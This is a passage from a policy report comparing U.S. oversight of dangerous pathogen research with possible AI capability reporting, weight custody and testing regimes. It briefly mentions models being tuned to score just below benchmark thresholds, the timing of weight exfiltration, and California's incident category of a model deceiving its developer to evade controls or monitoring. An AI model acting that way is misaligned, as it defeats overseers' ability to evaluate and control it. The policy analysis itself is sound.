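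HHS did not publish the review group's membership, the members' qualifications or how they applied the criteria. The auditors knew too little about the members to assess the group's expertise. The group's chair said that secrecy protected members' privacy and the integrity of the process, and officials reported that staff had faced threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. HHS also wanted to protect the ideas in unfunded proposals, and NIH thought reviewers would speak more frankly in private.

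These are good reasons to keep some names and proposal details secret, but weaker reasons not to explain how the group reached its recommendations. NIH already publishes its selection and scoring rules for ordinary grant reviews, and GAO asked HHS to find similar information it could safely release.

The NSABB reached its own conclusions in the same month. It was concerned less about secrecy than about the definition, which covered only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. In a draft report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*, the board warned that this emphasis "could result in overlooking some research". It wanted to include moderately transmissible or virulent pathogens, and the government adopted much of this advice in its 2024 policy.

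GAO had less success. HHS neither accepted nor rejected its recommendations on the referral standard and openness, and had not carried out either by December 2025. The delay was unusual, because HHS and other departments had carried out 49 of GAO's 58 recommendations on the safety of pathogen research over the previous decade.

The auditors also found in 2026 that agencies were already collecting much of the missing information. In December 2024, for example, the agencies sent a White House adviser the results of their risk reviews of DURC projects and the safety measures for each. FDA officials said they did not publish such information because nobody required them to. Officials at CDC and ASPR supported releasing totals, including how many proposals agencies had turned down because of risk.

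### Disagreement about the benefits

Panels have little agreed evidence for weighing benefits. When GAO interviewed eight experts for its 2026 audit, seven said that risky gain-of-function research had advanced scientific knowledge. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. GAO chose the experts to represent a range of views, so the split does not measure opinion in the field.

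Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a benefit. Supporters of the research count results that add to general knowledge of a virus and help someone design a vaccine years later. Critics count only research that developers used directly, and one expert argued that companies make vaccines against threats found in nature, which may never include the mutation a laboratory has studied. The H5N1 experiments were useful by the supporters' standard because they identified changes to watch for as the virus spreads among mammals, but not by the critics' standard, since they had produced no approved vaccine or drug. A panel that does not state its standard can conclude from the same evidence either that the research was beneficial or that it was not.

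### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and Fouchier's reply

Estimates of risk differ even more widely. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby multiplied three numbers to estimate the expected number of deaths from a year's work on a dangerous, transmissible flu virus in one laboratory.

- **Accident rate.** From infections in American laboratories that handled select agents, they put the chance that someone would catch the virus at about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year.
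- **Chance of spread.** Mathematical models of outbreaks suggested that one infected worker would start a pandemic with a probability between 5 and 60 percent. Multiplying by 0.2 percent gives a chance of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent a year, or one pandemic in every 1,000 to 10,000 years of work.
- **Deaths.** Suppose the pandemic infects a third of a world population of seven billion. If it kills 1 percent of those infected, about 23 million people die. If it kills 60 percent, close to the share of deaths among confirmed H5N1 patients, 1.4 billion die.

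Multiplying the low ends gives about 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.4 million, the range Lipsitch and Inglesby published. These figures are averages over a very large number of possible years, nearly all of which would have no deaths and a very few of which would have an enormous number.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier argued in reply that an average for many American laboratories was a poor guide to the risk at his own in Rotterdam, which had extra physical barriers, vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs and a quarantine plan. He reduced the probability for each of these protections and concluded that the expected wait for such an accident was about 33 billion years. His figure differs from Lipsitch and Inglesby's by a factor of 3 million to 33 million.

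This gap comes from the accident rate and the chance of spread, and above all from whether the estimates use the record of other laboratories or the design of one. The death toll cannot explain it, because Fouchier was estimating how often an accident would happen. He was right that laboratories differ and that a well-equipped one should do better than average, but his method works only if the protections fail independently of each other.

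Suppose antiviral drugs and quarantine each fail to stop an infection one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But a worker who doesn't notice an exposure will neither take the drugs nor quarantine. If unnoticed exposures cause all the failures, both fail one time in 100. The SARS infections that laboratories failed to notice show that this can happen.

A good safety record cannot settle the dispute either. If laboratories work for a combined 100 years without an infection, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence only that the annual rate is below about 3 percent. Both Lipsitch and Inglesby's 0.2 percent and Fouchier's far lower figure fall within that range. Showing directly that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million years of laboratory work without an infection.

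The evidence therefore better supports the first estimate of how often workers become infected, which is at least based on infections that occurred. It does little to support any exact estimate of deaths. The range from 2,000 to 1.4 million comes mainly from the assumed fatality rate, which nobody could know for an altered virus that had never infected a person.

### Probabilities for AI models

There is less data for making the same calculation about an AI model. Laboratories have decades of infection reports, though incomplete ones. No AI model is known to have caused a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic, and a long run without one would prove little, for the reason just given. The record also goes out of date quickly, because even a long safe period with models that could not help anyone grow a pathogen is almost no evidence about the first model that can.

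Deliberate misuse is harder to estimate than a laboratory accident because attackers may change their plans when a better tool appears. To estimate AI risk, reviewers then need the number of people who would try, the share who would succeed and the harm each would do. If they can narrow each of these only to within a factor of 100, the product covers a range of 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, which is roughly the gap between Fouchier's risk estimate and those of his critics.

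A panel reviewing AI models could follow Gryphon and concentrate on relative risk, which tests can help it estimate. The panel would still have to choose how much extra risk to accept, and it should state that choice openly as a judgement. It could also publish its estimate for each input so that critics can identify the ones they dispute.

*Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023), a response to a government consultation by the think tank Institute for Progress, proposed that NIH set up a forecasting team to estimate the probability that an experiment would push a pathogen past a fixed level of transmissibility or virulence. This could work well for questions that experiments answer within months, because NIH could compare the forecasts with the results and learn which forecasters to trust. Reviewers of AI systems could do the same with forecasts of test scores. Neither group would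 learn much about the accuracy of its forecasts of pandemics or other catastrophes, because these events are too rare to test the forecasts against.

### The review board of 2026

The July 2026 policy replaces P3CO's review group with a single board for all federal agencies, called the independent third-party review body. It reviews proposals that could potentially lead to dangerous gain-of-function research and advises the agency that wants to fund them. The U.S. Government has changed several of the features that GAO criticised:

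| | P3CO review group | 2026 review board |
|---|---|---|
| Whose proposals | Those HHS might fund | Those any federal agency might fund |
| Main question | Do the benefits justify the risks? | Is this dangerous gain-of-function research, which the policy bans? |
| Members | HHS officials whose names the department kept secret | Officials and outside experts, who must be named and have no conflicts of interest |
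| Target time | None in the eight criteria | 90 days after receiving the documents, or 30 days by a faster route |
| Public reporting | Short descriptions of reviewed projects | A yearly report on its recommendations |

The most important change is in the main question reviewers must answer. P3CO's group could support very dangerous work if it expected enough benefit. The new board has to confirm that a project falls outside the ban, so benefits should carry less weight, although reviewers may still consider a project's value for vaccines and other countermeasures. The board therefore avoids some of the comparisons that divided GAO's experts, but its decisions depend more on how banned research is defined, and that definition uses undefined terms such as "substantial risk".

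The board's members must cover many fields, including microbiology, medicine, ethics and public health. Cybersecurity, law enforcement and national security are new to the list, while the funding agency's perspective, which P3CO expressly included, has been dropped. Intelligence, defence and law enforcement agencies must also have a chance to share what they know. They might know whether a hostile group is looking for a particular method, which a panel of biologists could only guess. But such evidence would probably be secret, so the public would struggle to judge the board's advice, as it did after the NSABB's classified briefing on H5N1.

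The board is less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, and each agency still makes the final decision on its own grants. The policy requires the board to provide its members' names but not to publish them, and it does not specify who appoints them. A critic quoted by Infection Control Today asked "who chooses who sits at the table". But agencies must send the board researchers' attestations as well as the projects the agencies think need review, so the board depends less on the funders' judgement than P3CO's group did.

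The 90-day period is a target "to the extent practicable" and starts only when the board has the full documents. The 30-day route is for research that responds directly to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. The head of the funding agency may request it only after consulting two White House officials, and only if the potential benefits exceed the risks. The agency therefore has to make the central judgement about risks and benefits before it can ask the board for a quick opinion.

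Agencies had until October 18, 2026, to establish the board. By early December there was no public sign that they had done so, and they had announced no members, charter or procedures, though they may have set it up without an announcement. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the projects NIH paused in 2025 stay suspended until the board is ready. Until then, researchers whose work might be harmless have no way to get that confirmed.

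### Who should judge AI reports, and how quickly

NIH both funded flu research and decided whether to send it for outside review. A government could repeat this arrangement by sending AI reports to the department that promotes its AI industry. That department would probably have the technical staff and the companies' trust, and an isolated regulator might lack both. But P3CO shows that moving the final review to another office achieves little if the agency that funds or promotes the work still chooses which cases that office sees. Developers could send every capability report to the promoting department and an independent reviewer at the same time, so that neither could keep a case from the other.

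GAO's proposals on openness would mostly work for AI too. A reviewing body could publish its members' qualifications, its criteria, the number of reports it received and how often it asked for changes, while keeping dangerous methods secret. If officials face threats, it could leave out their names. But totals would reveal more than they do in most fields, because there are few leading developers. If the body reported that it had asked for one delay in a year when only one company postponed a model, readers could identify the company. P3CO had the same difficulty with four projects, but HHS still published short descriptions of them.

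Speed is a harder problem. If six companies each released a major new version every two months, the reviewers would receive 36 models a year. If each review took 90 days, about nine models would be under review at any time, and a company would have its next version ready before the review of its last one ended. With 30-day reviews, about three would be under review at any time, but the reviewers would still handle nine times as many cases in a year as P3CO's group had received in total by July 2025.

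Government panels could save time by approving a range of capabilities instead of a single model. A later version would need a new review only if it scored much higher on dangerous tasks than the version the panel had examined. Companies could also submit their test plans and safeguards while a model was still in training, so the panel would have only the results to review in the final weeks.

Rules, like reviews, can fall behind. Wolinetz (2024) testified to the Senate that the government had repeatedly re-examined and revised biosafety and biosecurity policy over more than twenty years. Yet the 2014 pause lasted over three years while officials worked out a replacement. During a similar delay in AI, developers would release many generations of models.

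A pathogen project that needs the new board's advice cannot receive federal money until the board gives that advice, so a slow board delays research but does not let a dangerous experiment go ahead. An AI company, however, already has the model and may not need government money. A law on AI reports would therefore have to specify whether the company must wait for an answer, and whether it may release the model if the reviewers miss their deadline.

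## The Select Agent Program: registration, custody and reports of loss

A laboratory needs the government's permission to keep anthrax, plague or Ebola. Unlike the research policies, the select agent rules are law, so they bind private companies and individuals whether or not they take federal money. Registration lets officials know who holds a dangerous organism before anything goes wrong.

### The law and the list

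CDC and an Agriculture Department agency jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program under the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002. HHS regulates agents that threaten people under part 73 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (42 CFR 73). The Department of Agriculture regulates those that threaten plants (7 CFR 331) and animals (9 CFR 121). Some agents, such as anthrax, threaten both people and livestock, so both departments regulate them.

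The most dangerous agents belong to a more strictly regulated category called Tier 1, which includes smallpox, Ebola, anthrax, plague and foot-and-mouth disease. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) describes them as the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or severe damage to the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered institutions were registered for at least one Tier 1 agent.

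The rules do not cover dead microbes, microbes in their natural environment or small amounts of certain toxins. A scientist may hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering, but only 1 milligram of botulinum toxin. HHS can also exempt a weakened strain, but the exemption ends if someone restores the strain's virulence.

### Registration, access and inspection

An applicant tells the program which agents it wants to hold, who will handle them, what work they will do and in which rooms. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate. Under the HHS rules in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, a certificate covers one physical location and specific agents and activities, and lasts at most three years. The institution must appoint a Responsible Official with the authority to enforce the rules on site. It needs approval before it changes anything on its registration. The Federal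 Select Agent Program approved 960 such changes in 2024, about four per institution.

Everyone with access needs separate approval. As *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes, applicants submit a form and two fingerprint cards to the FBI, which searches its records for legal bars such as a serious criminal conviction. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. That year, the FBI identified 18 applicants whom the law barred.

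A records check cannot identify someone with a clean past who later decides to steal. For Tier 1 agents, institutions must therefore judge each person's suitability before granting access, keep monitoring it, and have staff report problems with their own or a colleague's fitness for the work. Institutions also need at least three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must be strong enough to delay an intruder until they do.

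Before an agent moves between institutions, the government must authorise the transfer, and the recipient must be registered for that agent. The recipient must confirm delivery within two business days and notify the program immediately if a package is more than 48 hours late. The program approved 231 transfers in 2024.

Possessing a listed agent without registration can be a crime. Inspectors may arrive without warning and copy any relevant record. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024. The program suspended or revoked no registrations that year, and it referred one institution for further investigation and a possible fine. The program takes the small number of serious cases as a sign that most institutions comply. That is plausible given how often it inspects them, although lenient inspectors would produce similar figures.

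A few experiments with listed agents need approval in advance, such as making an agent resistant to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control. NIH had no power to require such approval for Boston University's privately funded coronavirus experiment. But the select agent rules cover only listed agents, and horsepox is not listed, so they would not have applied to Tonix's project even if it had been done in an American laboratory.

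### Reporting a theft, loss or release

A release means any exposure of a worker to the agent or any escape beyond the laboratory's primary barriers. Reports move through the system in this order:

1. Anyone with approved access who learns of a theft, loss or release, or sees signs that someone has altered the inventory, tells the Responsible Official immediately. The same duty covers lost keys and passwords.
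2. The institution immediately notifies CDC or the Department of Agriculture by telephone, fax or email. It names the agent and estimates how much is involved, where the incident happened and when. It also notifies law enforcement of a theft or loss.
3. Within seven calendar days, the institution submits a written report on APHIS/CDC Form 3.
4. Once a year, the two departments tell Congress how many notices they received and what kind. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) traces this duty to the 2002 legislation.

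An institution must report a theft or loss immediately, even if it has already recovered the material. The rules do not define "immediately" in hours, a weakness they share with EcoHealth's grant. But they name the office to call, and they let the institution give estimates first and a full account later. A similar arrangement would suit an AI company that suspects a theft, because the company could warn the government before it knew exactly what the intruder had taken.

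### Laboratories that find an agent unexpectedly

A hospital laboratory testing a feverish patient's blood may unexpectedly find the plague bacterium. It must report the finding on a separate form, Form 4, whether or not it is registered, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance Document for the Completion of APHIS/CDC Form 4*. The laboratory must submit the form within seven days for any select agent, and must also call or email immediately if the agent is one of the most dangerous.

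The laboratory must keep the sample secure and, usually within the same seven days, destroy it or transfer it to a registered institution. If it does all this, it does not have to register. The exemption gives the laboratory a strong reason to report, because if it didn't, it would possess the agent illegally. The government can relax the reporting duty during a widespread outbreak, as it did for bird flu in 2024, so that repetitive reports do not overwhelm officials.

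The program processed 1,484 identification reports in 2024. Unregistered laboratories accounted for 23 percent of those CDC handled and 44 percent of those the Department of Agriculture handled, about 360 in total.

This duty is the closest match in American biosecurity law to a report of an unexpected AI capability. A company testing its model's programming skills, or an outside researcher, may discover that the model can break into well-defended computer systems. A rule based on Form 4 would require whoever discovers this to report it, and could protect them from penalties if they report promptly and keep the details secure. But a hospital laboratory has a list of named organisms and established tests for them, while an AI researcher may first have to recognise that an unfamiliar result is dangerous. The rule would therefore work best for listed capabilities that experts already know how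 to test.

Institutions also find select agents in their own freezers. CDC counted at least 100 reports since 2003 of agents found with people or institutions not registered to hold them. Many had belonged to scientists who had since left. Some had obsolete names on their labels, and others had gone unused since long before the regulations existed. A well-known example is the smallpox virus that FDA researchers found in 2014.

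In January 2024 CDC proposed an explicit duty to report such discoveries immediately on a new form. The duty was still not in the regulations in August 2026. The following month CDC asked for comments on the form, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), an article from the training company Learn Laws. People who report a forgotten vial are also admitting to unregistered possession, and CDC wants the form partly to help it assess violations. Someone who fears a penalty could therefore quietly destroy the vial instead.

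Unexpected possession appears to be common in Canada too. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* found that accidental possession or production made up 64 to 86 percent of incidents without an exposure in the years 2018 to 2022. Canada's reporting system received one report of theft in that period, and investigators found that no theft had taken place.

### How often agents go missing

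Henkel and colleagues at CDC studied every American report of a theft, loss or release from 2004 to 2010. *Pathogen Security* counts 727 reports, including 88 of losses, 639 of releases and none of thefts. Investigators confirmed only one of the losses, a sample of a fungus that causes lung infections. It disappeared during one of the 3,412 transfers in those years, and the FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed it.

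The releases led to 11 infections. None was fatal or spread to another person, according to CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013). About 10,000 people had access to the agents each year.

The number of reports rose from 16 in the first year to 269 in 2010. Henkel and colleagues thought the increase probably reflected training and clearer guidance about what to report. If they were right, most incidents in the early years went unreported. A new AI reporting system could follow the same pattern, so a rise in reports in the first few years would not necessarily mean that AI had become more dangerous.

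The figures for 2024 were similar to those for 2010, with nine reported losses, 273 releases and no thefts. One institution found its missing sample. The other eight losses were problems with records, such as a scientist using up a sample without updating the inventory. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the releases. Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after an exposure, 876 were at these laboratories. The causes the program lists include staff handling a patient's sample on an open bench, without suitable protection, before anyone knows what it contains. None of the exposures caused illness.

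These counts depend on people reporting their own mistakes. A laboratory with no reports for several years may be unusually careful, or it may be missing or hiding incidents. HHS's inspector general examined this problem in *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018). *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds that all earlier lists of such events are incomplete, partly because they rely on self-reporting.

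Changes to the list also affect the totals. Six of the 11 infections in Henkel's study involved *Brucella*, bacteria that cause a flu-like illness. HHS took the three *Brucella* species off the list in January 2025, after CDC argued that the disease is treatable, rarely kills and hardly ever spreads between people. One commenter had warned that removal would lead hospitals to stop reporting exposures. The three species accounted for 240 of the identification reports in 2024, so a lower total in later years may reflect only the shorter list.

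### Live anthrax that laboratories thought was dead

The program's best-known failures involved material that nobody had lost or stolen. A year after CDC's 2014 anthrax mistake, it emerged that Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army test site in Utah, had made the same mistake on a much larger scale by shipping live anthrax to many other laboratories.

The rules do not cover dead agents, so the senders did not treat these shipments as transfers of a select agent, and the people who opened them took fewer precautions than live anthrax requires. An accurate inventory would not have revealed the problem, because the custody system depended on the sender being right that the bacteria were dead.

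Current federal rules (eCFR) require laboratories to test whether their method of killing an agent works. The lead scientist must sign a certificate that accompanies the material. If live agent is found after a shipment, the Responsible Official must notify the government immediately. AI developers could face a similar problem if they treated a model as safe because they had removed a dangerous ability. A comparable rule would require them to test whether the removal worked and to report if the ability later returned.

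GAO has also criticised the program for not being fully independent, since CDC and the Department of Agriculture run laboratories that it regulates. This conflict of interest matters most in the highest-containment laboratories, where five of the eight institutions approved to work at that level in 2024 belonged to the federal government. GAO also found in 2017 that the program had not formally assessed which activities posed the greatest risk, and so might not be concentrating its inspections on them.

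### NIH's separate incident reports

NIH has its own reporting system. Its current guidelines cover institutions that receive NIH funding and work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so an accident with an unmodified virus can fall outside them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a broader replacement in August 2026, and the comment period ended on October 19. The table uses NIH's (2026) summary of the changes.

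| | Select agent rules | Current NIH guidelines | NIH draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone who holds or identifies a listed agent | NIH-supported institutions that work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Institutions with any NIH funding that do laboratory research with biohazards |
| Incidents | Thefts, losses, exposures of workers and escapes | Significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses | Infections, releases that could endanger the community, violations, all incidents at the two highest containment levels and some at lower levels |
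| Public access | Yearly totals | Reports available under the Freedom of Information Act | All reports on the institution's website |

Under the current guidelines, institutions have 30 days to report most incidents but must report more serious exposures immediately. The draft would leave NIH more time for serious cases by keeping many minor incidents away from it. For example, a report of a bite from a laboratory animal at a lower containment level would usually go only to the institution's safety staff.

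But institutions would have to publish even these minor reports. Although other laboratories could learn from them, staff might hesitate to report an embarrassing spill that anyone could read about. In 2013, Joseph Kanabrocki, a biosafety official at the University of Chicago, suggested a different way to encourage openness. He told CIDRAP News that the select agent program should separate workers' exposures from thefts and losses. Occasional exposures are inevitable, he said, and people would report them more readily if officials treated them as a workplace health matter.

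### Costs to research

It is hard to measure how much the rules have slowed science. Dias and colleagues (2010) compared the number of papers published on anthrax and Ebola, and the money spent on that research, before and after the 2002 law. The number of papers grew, but scientists published fewer for each dollar. This fits the complaint that the rules made research more expensive. But the government also increased biodefence spending sharply after the anthrax letters, and new laboratories and inexperienced teams could have lowered output per dollar even without the rules. The number of papers is also a poor measure of their value.

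Livestock researchers complained that listing *Brucella abortus* made it harder to develop better vaccines and tests for farm animals. When CDC asked in 2020 whether to keep several agents on the list, 286 commenters supported removing it for this reason. The comments identify research that the rules were holding back, but their number does not measure opinion among scientists generally, because people burdened by a rule are more likely to comment on it.

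Registration can also take years. Of the 15 new applications that the program considered in 2024, 12 dated from earlier years, including two from 2019. Applicants may have caused some of the delay, but a similar wait for permission to hold an AI model would outlast the model's commercial life.

The prosecution of Thomas Butler showed scientists that reporting a loss could lead to criminal charges. Butler studied plague at Texas Tech University and reported in January 2003 that vials of the bacterium were missing. After a large FBI investigation, prosecutors charged him with lying about the vials and with many other offences. A jury acquitted him of lying about the vials but convicted him of other charges, including financial offences and an unlicensed shipment of plague samples to Tanzania, and he went to prison.

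The authorities had good reason to investigate missing plague bacteria. But other scientists could conclude that reporting a loss might lead investigators to examine everything else they had done. A law on AI reports could reduce this fear by limiting how prosecutors may use a report made promptly and honestly, while letting them pursue serious offences they discover independently.

### Custody of model weights

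Registration would let a government know who holds the weights of the most capable AI models, where they keep them and who has access to them. Under the select agent rules, anyone able to gain possession of an agent has access to it, even if they never work with it. The same definition would be useful for AI, where it would include a cloud company's system administrators if they could copy the weights. The rule that a certificate covers one location would suit AI less well, because a company may run copies of the same model in several data centres and move them within hours.

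Loss reports would work worst for AI models. In the select agent program, a loss means someone cannot account for material. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. In 2024, CDC proposed defining theft as "the unauthorized taking and removing" of an agent, which would not clearly cover copying either.

Microbes pose a milder form of this problem because they multiply. A dishonest employee could take a drop from a vial and grow the bacteria elsewhere without changing the number of vials. The select agent rules deal with this partly by controlling and recording who enters the laboratory. An AI company could record every use of the weights and watch for unusually large transfers out of its network.

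CDC's proposed definition of a release would be a better trigger for AI reports. It includes equipment failures that make it reasonable to expect that an agent has escaped, even if nobody has found it outside. Under a similar rule, a developer would report a break-in to a computer that held its model weights, even without proof that the intruder had copied them.

The Tier 1 rule on delaying intruders would also carry over to AI companies. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, an intruder could copy one terabyte of model weights in about 13 minutes. If the company limited outgoing traffic from the computers storing the weights to 10 megabits per second, copying would take about nine days, and security staff would have much longer to notice. A model with many users would need a higher limit, which would shorten the delay, and an employee could still carry the weights out on a drive.

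Once someone has copied the weights, the developer may never regain control of them. Investigators can recover a stolen drive but cannot be sure the thief made no other copies. A report of stolen weights would therefore be useful mainly as a warning, so that officials could prepare for misuse.

Registration would do little about models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The select agent rules do not cover a microbe in its natural environment, but they apply to a scientist who collects and grows it. The equivalent for published weights would be to register everyone who downloaded a dangerous model. No government could realistically enforce that across thousands of anonymous downloads in many countries, so governments would have to decide whether to restrict a model before its developer published it.

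## What AI developers report to governments today

No federal law requires an American AI developer to tell the government that its model has a dangerous capability. A developer may let federal officials test a model before release, but these arrangements are voluntary and largely secret. California and the European Union require some reports, mostly about incidents or models that are ready for sale.

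### Notice of planned training

For about fifteen months, the United States required AI developers to report planned work under President Biden's 2023 executive order. The order applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to biological models above a lower threshold. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), developers had to describe their training activities, state who owned and held the model weights, and share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously.

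The reports went to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule to collect them every quarter and ask about training runs planned for the next six months, but it never completed the rule. The legal authority for the reporting was also open to doubt. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry's role in national defence, and officials had previously used the relevant section only for limited surveys of defence companies. A permanent reporting system went much further. The question became less urgent when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) recounts.

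The European Union now imposes the clearest reporting duty on AI developers. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. A company that plans a large enough training run may therefore have to give notice before the model is finished. Officials learn from the notice that a powerful model is coming, but not what it will be able to do.

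### Voluntary testing before release

Trump's own order came on June 2, 2026. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text of Executive Order 14409, which sets up the following process:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
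2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying and code-breaking agency, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
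4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences early.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Developers can decline to take part, and those that do take part can release their models whatever the testers find. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version would have allowed 90 days for the review.

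Officials can examine the model themselves, which is an advantage over the biological system. NIH had to rely on EcoHealth's account of an experiment in Wuhan, whereas the NSA can run its own tests and may find an ability that the developer missed. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide a novice through growing a pathogen would not become a covered frontier model for that reason alone.

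The NSA director also has two roles that are usually better kept apart. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, assess the standard. A classified benchmark does have advantages, because if the tests were public, attackers would learn which skills worry the government, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. Outside experts with security clearances could check the tests while keeping them secret.

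### The unpublished framework

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration finished the detailed framework by its August 1 deadline but would not reveal its contents. Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about White House meetings with AI companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), these sources described a covered model as one with closed weights, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework did not clearly define the last two terms. It excluded open models, whose developers publish the weights, even though nobody can recall these models after release.

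The sources also described limits on employees' access to a model during the review, high-security storage, and detailed logs of who used the model. These precautions resemble the select agent rules on custody. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing at that stage gives results that are more relevant to the version customers will use, but it comes late, as the review of the H5N1 manuscripts did. By then, the company may already have used the model internally for months.

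Companies outside the meetings do not know what standard they would have to meet. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) says critics fear that the government is quietly choosing which developers get a head start. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA's deputy director did not identify the participants when he discussed the agency's wish for access to all AI models.

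Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the programme's text, list of participants and legal authority under the Freedom of Information Act, and then sued four agencies. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the information would lose its value within weeks because new models were already going through the review. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. By contrast, HHS's P3CO panel had published criteria, although it was also secretive.

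### The Commerce Department's testing centre

A second, older federal channel is model testing. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and signed further testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026 (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), reflects a September order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

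NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks the centre evaluates, so the centre covers the biological dangers that the NSA's benchmark leaves out. But its evaluations are unclassified and its agreements are voluntary, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no statute defines its responsibilities. A later administration could end the work without asking Congress, as happened with the 2023 reporting rule.

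The current administration has reduced the centre's independence. In June, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Closer ties might help the centre get a quick decision on an alarming result, but they also make it easier for political staff to influence which results become public.

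Six AI companies signed a separate accord with Trump on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

A stricter bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Developers would have to hand over information on request, including model weights, and could not release a model without complying. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse when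 the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### Reports of incidents

The state laws and the European rules require more of developers after an incident. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers similar companies. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports. Developers that don't sign the code must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

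| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident |
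| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two involve death or bodily injury, caused by either unauthorised access to model weights or the developer's loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

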